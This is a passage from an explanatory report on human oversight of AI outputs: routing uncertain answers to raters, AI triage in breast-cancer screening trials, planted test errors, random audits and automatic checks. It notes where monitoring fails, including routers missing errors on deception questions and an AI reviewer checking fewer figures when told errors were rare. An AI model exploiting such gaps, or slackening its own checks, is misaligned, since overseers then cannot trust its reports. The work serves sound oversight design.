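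Routing also made the quotations more useful. With them, the majority of raters was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, and the error rate of the whole process fell from 12.3% to 8.7%. The rating took about 100 hours, because several people rated each sentence, and produced about 69 more right answers than the AI alone.

The rule sent raters 280 sentences, which contained about 111 of the AI's roughly 236 mistakes. The AI was confident about the other 125, so no person reviewed them, and even flawless raters would have raised accuracy to only about 93.5%. The researchers also chose the 62% threshold because it worked well on these same sentences, which probably inflates the result a little, though a range of thresholds below 74% also beat the AI alone. When they repeated the experiment with more practised raters, routing reached 90.3% accuracy without any quotations.

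### Why most routers added nothing

Shi and colleagues tried to repeat this success on their eight sets of questions. Some routers picked whichever answer had the higher confidence score, the model's or the raters'. Others sent a question to people when the model's confidence fell below a threshold, and others used a statistical model to predict which source would be right. The researchers combined these rules with different ways of measuring confidence and with raters who had or had not received AI help, which gave 260 configurations.

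On average, the routers scored 0.3 points below the better single source, which was sometimes the model and sometimes the raters. This average favours the routers somewhat, because for each configuration the researchers counted whichever rule did best on the test questions. But the comparison is also a strict one, because an organisation would not always know in advance which source was better. Some configurations did raise accuracy, but usually by much less than a perfect router would have.

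One reason is that the models' confidence was a poor guide to their errors. A standard measure of this is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random confidence scores would give an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ones would give 1. Sonnet's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.73 and Gemini's had 0.68. Agreement among the human raters was an even weaker sign that they were right, at 0.64.

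Suppose 350 of a model's 1,000 answers are wrong, and its confidence scores for right and wrong answers follow two overlapping normal curves with an AUROC of 0.73. If the 300 least confident answers went to a person, about 175 of them would be wrong and 125 right. The person would never see the other 175 or so errors, and could introduce new ones by changing answers that were already right.

Calibrating the scores, so that answers scored at 70% are right 70% of the time, doesn't solve this. Shi and colleagues found that calibration made the scores more accurate on average but not necessarily better at picking out errors. They also trained probes, small programs that estimate from a model's internal activity whether its answer is right. With the small open model Qwen 3.5 9B, these helped on some sets of questions but not consistently.

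Weak scores may not be the whole explanation. At their overall rates with Sonnet, raters would correct 36.7% of the 175 wrong answers in the example and change 24% of the 125 right answers to wrong ones, so routing would still gain about 3.4 points. They probably did worse on the questions the model was unsure about, because many of those are hard for people too. Jain and colleagues' raters had an advantage on such questions because they could look up the facts themselves. Their fact-checker also did only one task, so a given confidence score meant roughly the same thing each time.

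The most dangerous errors may be the hardest to route to a person. On the questions about deception, Shi and colleagues found that a router based on the model's consistency and one based on the question's content missed many of the same errors. The content-based router sent people more of the errors they could fix, but it also replaced more of the model's right answers. Raters whose AI help broke the question into parts were more confident, so the routers selected their answers more often, but routing with their answers was no more accurate than routing with unaided raters' answers.

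### Breast-cancer screening in Sweden and Germany

The strongest field evidence that dividing work differently between people and AI can work comes from breast-cancer screening. In Sweden and Germany, two radiologists normally read every mammogram, although fewer than one in 100 women screened is found to have cancer. Two large studies used AI to direct some of the radiologists' attention.

MASAI, a Swedish trial, randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk and marked suspicious areas on the images. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, one radiologist read the mammograms with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. A person therefore read every mammogram, and the AI's score determined only whether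 a second person did too.

PRAIM, a German study, kept both radiologists and used AI to prompt a second look. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women and 119 radiologists at 12 sites. The software tagged more than half of the examinations as normal in the radiologist's worklist. For the small number it rated highly suspicious, it showed nothing until the radiologist had judged the images. If the radiologist saw nothing suspicious, an alert then showed where to look again, and the radiologist could accept or reject it.

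Radiologists' results depend on how often they recall healthy women for more tests and how often they miss cancers. Some missed cancers come to light as interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings.

| | MASAI, with AI | MASAI, standard | PRAIM, with AI | PRAIM, standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled per 1,000 | 22 | 20 | 37.4 | 38.3 |
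| Interval cancers per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 | not reported | not reported |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% | not reported | not reported |

MASAI's recall figures come from an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that analysis alongside the later results. Over the whole trial, routing also reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44.2%. Screening correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in each group.

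### How much the screening results prove

The final results of the MASAI trial show that AI-supported reading was not much worse at avoiding interval cancers (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). There were 82 in the AI group and 93 in the other (Lund University, *AI support in breast cancer screening*). AusDoc's headline reports this as a 12% reduction, but the difference could easily be due to chance, since the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept anything up to 20% more, so the trial met its goal.

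Radiologists with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only about 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared in the following two years, so most of the extra cancers would apparently not have been noticed in that time. Finding them earlier may save lives, but some may have been so slow-growing that they would never have caused harm. Sánchez points out that MASAI did not measure deaths from breast cancer or such overdiagnosis.

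PRAIM's results need more caution because radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI viewer, so women were not assigned to the groups at random. Before adjustment, the AI group had more detections per 1,000 (6.4 against 6.0) but also more recalls (44.5 against 38.4). Eisemann and colleagues adjusted for which radiologists read the images and what the AI predicted, and the results held up when they varied the method, but the favourable recall rate depends entirely on that adjustment. Some of the research team also worked for Vara, the company that makes the software. The rate of interval cancers, which would show what the radiologists still missed, was left for later follow-up, according to CancerNetwork's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Leads to Increased Breast Cancer Detection Rate*.

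Both studies compare radiologists who have AI with radiologists who don't. They are good evidence for adopting the AI, but neither tested the AI alone, so they can't measure the full value of the radiologists' review. MASAI also can't separate the benefit of routing from the benefit of the marks on the images.

PRAIM offers some clues about where the radiologists' time mattered. The software showed its alert on 2,233 examinations. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of these alerts, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Reviewing all 2,233 examinations at the median of 99 seconds each would take about 61 hours, or 18 minutes per cancer, though the second radiologist might have found some of these cancers anyway. In the AI group, people also found 20 cancers among the 154,891 examinations that the software had tagged as normal. Reading those once, at the median of 16 seconds each, would take about 690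 hours, or 34 hours per cancer.

Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the examinations tagged as normal, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than with standard reading, and recalls would have been 15% lower. A Norwegian analysis of past three-dimensional mammograms also supports AI triage. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) reports from that analysis that triage could cut human reading by about 70% while missing 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found. Whether this trade-off is acceptable depends on how the hospital uses the time it saves.

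The normal tag may also have made radiologists less careful. In the standard group, where radiologists couldn't see the tag, they found 25 cancers among 107,164 examinations tagged normal, or 0.23 per 1,000. In the AI group, they found 0.13 per 1,000. The numbers are small and the groups differed in other ways, but the lower rate is consistent with errors of omission. A hospital that has people read these images as a safeguard may get less protection than it expects.

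### What made the screening designs work

The reviewers were trained specialists who could often recognise a cancer once they looked in the right place. But the online raters in Xu and colleagues' experiment could seldom answer the questions the model got wrong, so sending them those questions would not have helped much.

Screening programmes also learn the outcome, because further tests show whether a recalled woman has cancer and interval cancers reveal many of the misses. Developers can therefore use known outcomes to set a threshold, and researchers can tell whether a change to the process improves it. This takes time; MASAI enrolled its last participants in December 2022, and its interval cancer results appeared in January 2026.

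Some designs protected the radiologist's independent judgement. In PRAIM, the alert appeared only after the radiologist had decided, and radiologists rejected more than half of the alerts, so they were not simply deferring. ScreenTrustCAD, another study of AI in screening, hid the AI's results from both radiologists. Any examination above a set risk score went to a group discussion, even if neither radiologist had selected it. This use of AI as an independent third reader did better than standard double reading, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*.

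Judge-first review didn't help the physicians in Schlicker and colleagues' heart-sound experiment, but PRAIM's design raised the correction rate. Its alerts covered fewer than 1% of examinations, and each one pointed to an area that the radiologist could inspect. False alarms also did limited damage, because accepting an alert sent the case to a consensus conference of at least three radiologists. Only about half of the accepted alerts ended in a recall.

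Sending only some cases to a radiologist can improve screening even when the AI is worse than the radiologist overall. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* simulated this on past mammograms from 4,463 women with cancer and about 100,000 without. Alone, the AI was 2.6 percentage points worse than a radiologist at finding cancers and 2.0 points worse at clearing healthy women. When it decided only the 63% of cases where it was most confident and left the rest to the radiologist, the pair was 2.6 points better than the radiologist alone at finding cancers and 1.0 point better at clearing healthy women.

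Such results depend on a threshold that may not transfer to a new site. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that Google's mammography software did well on past images from the UK's National Health Service, but when researchers ran it on live cases at 12 sites, the scores had shifted and they had to reset the threshold. If a system that chooses which cases go to a person has a similar shift and nobody corrects it, it can send far too many cases or, worse, far too few.

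England is starting a £10 million trial of AI-assisted breast cancer screening that will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that recruitment has begun.

### Planted errors

Most organisations, unlike screening programmes, don't learn the outcome of every decision, but they can still measure how well their reviewers catch errors by inserting known ones. Airports have long done this with threat image projection, in which the X-ray machine adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the scan of a real passenger's bag. The system records whether the officer stops the bag.

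Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) explain in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that the practice is meant to keep officers vigilant as well as to test them. Real weapons are so rare that officers would otherwise almost never find one, and people miss more of what they seldom see. The planted images make threats appear more often and give officers regular feedback. At many airports, EU rules require officers whose detection rate on these images falls below a minimum to retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

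An organisation that uses AI can likewise plant wrong answers among the real outputs, as Anthropic did with a dangerous command in its experiment on permission prompts. It must stop any planted error that the reviewer accepts from taking effect. The ICO's *Human review*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, suggests a related method called "mystery shopping", in which an organisation gives reviewers deliberately misleading information when they disagree with the AI. This appears to test whether reviewers stand by a sound judgement under pressure.

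The number of planted errors depends on the precision required. For a 95% margin of ten percentage points either way, the usual formula is:

number of errors = 1.96² × c(1 − c) / 0.1²

Here c is the expected correction rate. The organisation needs about 96 planted errors if c is 50%, and about 62 if it is 20% or 80%. An organisation that can't estimate c should use 96, the largest number the formula gives for a ten-point margin. Halving the margin to five points requires four times as many planted errors.

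Each rate the organisation wants to measure needs its own full set of planted errors. If ten reviewers share 96 planted errors, the result is a good estimate for the team, but the margin of error for each reviewer is more than 30 points. Measuring each reviewer to within ten points would take 960 planted errors in total. Measuring correction rates for two kinds of error, such as wrong figures and missing clauses, takes a full set of each. Estimating the difference between two review designs to within ten points takes about 192 planted errors per design.

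Planted errors don't measure the damage rate, which has to be measured even more precisely than the correction rate. If the model is right 90% of the time, an error of ten points in the correction rate changes the estimated gain from review by one point, and so does an error of just over one point in the damage rate. To measure a damage rate of about 5% to within one point, an organisation needs roughly 1,800 outputs that it knows were right. If it tests reviewers only on planted errors, those who reject too much will score well.

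### Whether planted errors resemble real ones

The main objection to planting errors is that reviewers may find them more easily than real ones. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 airport officers to rate 600 images that a threat-projection system had produced at a European airport. The officers found 34% unrealistic, sometimes because the weapon seemed to pass through another object or lay where no attacker would put it, such as on top of a small purse. They found 65% of images unrealistic when the weapon was among loose items in a tray, but only 8% when it was in a bag.

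Officers at that airport detected 88% of the planted threats. If they caught every unrealistic one, they caught about 82% of the others. Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the official rate probably overstates how many real threats officers would find. They still consider the rate useful for comparing officers, because those who do better on planted threats also do better in certification tests. Their study measured how realistic the images looked, so it can't show whether planting them helps officers find real weapons.

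The gap could be larger in AI review. When a person invents a wrong answer, it tends to be one that another person would notice, such as an impossible date. The model's own mistakes are often plausible, and a reviewer may make the same ones. One remedy is to reuse errors that the model made and somebody later discovered. This still leaves out the errors nobody has discovered, which the organisation most needs to measure.

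Planting errors also changes the reviewing it is meant to measure. If 2% of outputs are wrong and the organisation plants as many again, reviewers face an error rate of nearly 4%. They will probably become more willing to reject outputs, as intended, but they may also reject more correct ones. If the planting stops, the measured correction rate will no longer apply. Reviewers who know about the planting might look for signs of a test instead of real mistakes.

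### Random audits of accepted outputs

Audits avoid this artificiality. The organisation draws a random sample of the outputs that reviewers accepted, and a second person checks them thoroughly. Lijo recommends that this person not know how the output was produced. Ideally, the auditor also forms a view before seeing the model's answer. Otherwise, the auditor will miss the errors that everyone finds plausible.

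Even if an audit finds no errors in k checks, the true error rate could be above zero. Lijo calculates its upper limit at 95% confidence as 1 − 0.05^(1/k), or roughly 3/k.

| Accepted outputs checked, all correct | Error rate is probably below |
|---|---|
| 59 | 5% |
| 149 | 2% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

The table shows why an audit has to check many more outputs when the model is rarely wrong than when it is often wrong. MASAI needed more than 100,000 women for the same reason. Following up women whose mammograms seemed normal is in effect an audit of everything the radiologists accepted, and fewer than two in 1,000 had an interval cancer.

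Auditing overrides as well as accepted outputs provides estimates of both the correction rate and the damage rate from reviewers' ordinary work. Suppose reviewers handle 10,000 outputs and override 300, and a check of all 300 shows that they fixed 150 errors and spoiled 150 right answers. An audit of 300 of the 9,700 accepted outputs finds six errors, or 2%, which implies about 194 in all. Reviewers therefore corrected about 44% of the model's errors (150 of 344) and spoiled about 1.6% of its right answers. Review has not improved overall accuracy, because reviewers introduced as many errors as they fixed.

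The 44% estimate is rough because six errors is a small number, and the true correction rate could be anywhere from about 26% to 68%. Planted errors give a more precise answer to a slightly different question, so audits and planted errors work best together. If reviewers catch 80% of the planted errors but audits suggest a correction rate near 44%, the planted errors are probably too easy.

The ICO advises organisations to log overrides and the reasons for them, and to document the size of their samples, how they draw them, and the accuracy they aim for. It also recommends a way to reopen decisions in case one reviewer turns out to be unreliable. An audit checks only a sample of decisions, so if it shows that a reviewer has let errors through, somebody has to go back and find the rest.

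### Automatic checks before a person looks

A program can remove some errors before they reach anyone by running tests on code, looking up each citation in a database, or comparing a quotation with its source. It applies the same standard to every output, so it isn't subject to fatigue or the rare-error effect. Jain and colleagues used such a check in their fact-checker to guarantee that the quotations raters saw appeared on the web pages it cited. Raters then had to judge only whether the quotation was trustworthy and relevant.

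Such a check can raise accuracy more than the reviewer does. In the earlier signal-detection example, a fairly skilled reviewer raised accuracy by about three points when 10% of outputs were wrong and by 0.2 points when 2% were. With a model that is wrong 10% of the time, this reviewer alone brings accuracy to about 93%. A program that removes four-fifths of the errors brings it to 98%, and the reviewer then adds 0.2 points. The reviewer might add even less, because the remaining errors would probably be harder to notice than the ones the program removed.

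Automatic checks catch only the kinds of errors somebody specified. A citation look-up would have exposed the invented court cases that lawyers filed, but it would not show that a lawyer had misrepresented a real case. Passing a check can also give false reassurance, as it may have done for some participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, so reviewers need to know what the check did not cover.

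Checks can also help by speeding up the person's own search. In Lijo's model, a reviewer takes five minutes on average to find an error. Suppose 5% of drafts are wrong, and links to sources or a list of changes cut this time to two and a half minutes. The best checking time then falls from about nine minutes to six, and the share of drafts that go out with an error halves, from 0.85% to 0.42%. Lijo presents this as a prediction, and nobody has yet tested it on people.

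Another model can do checks that a simple program can't, such as judging whether a source supports a claim. But it may make the same mistakes as the first model, and how much it checks can also vary. Lijo gave an AI reviewer nine figures per business brief to check against company filings. The reviewer let no wrong figures through when its instructions gave the true error rate. When they gave a tenth of that rate, it checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs.
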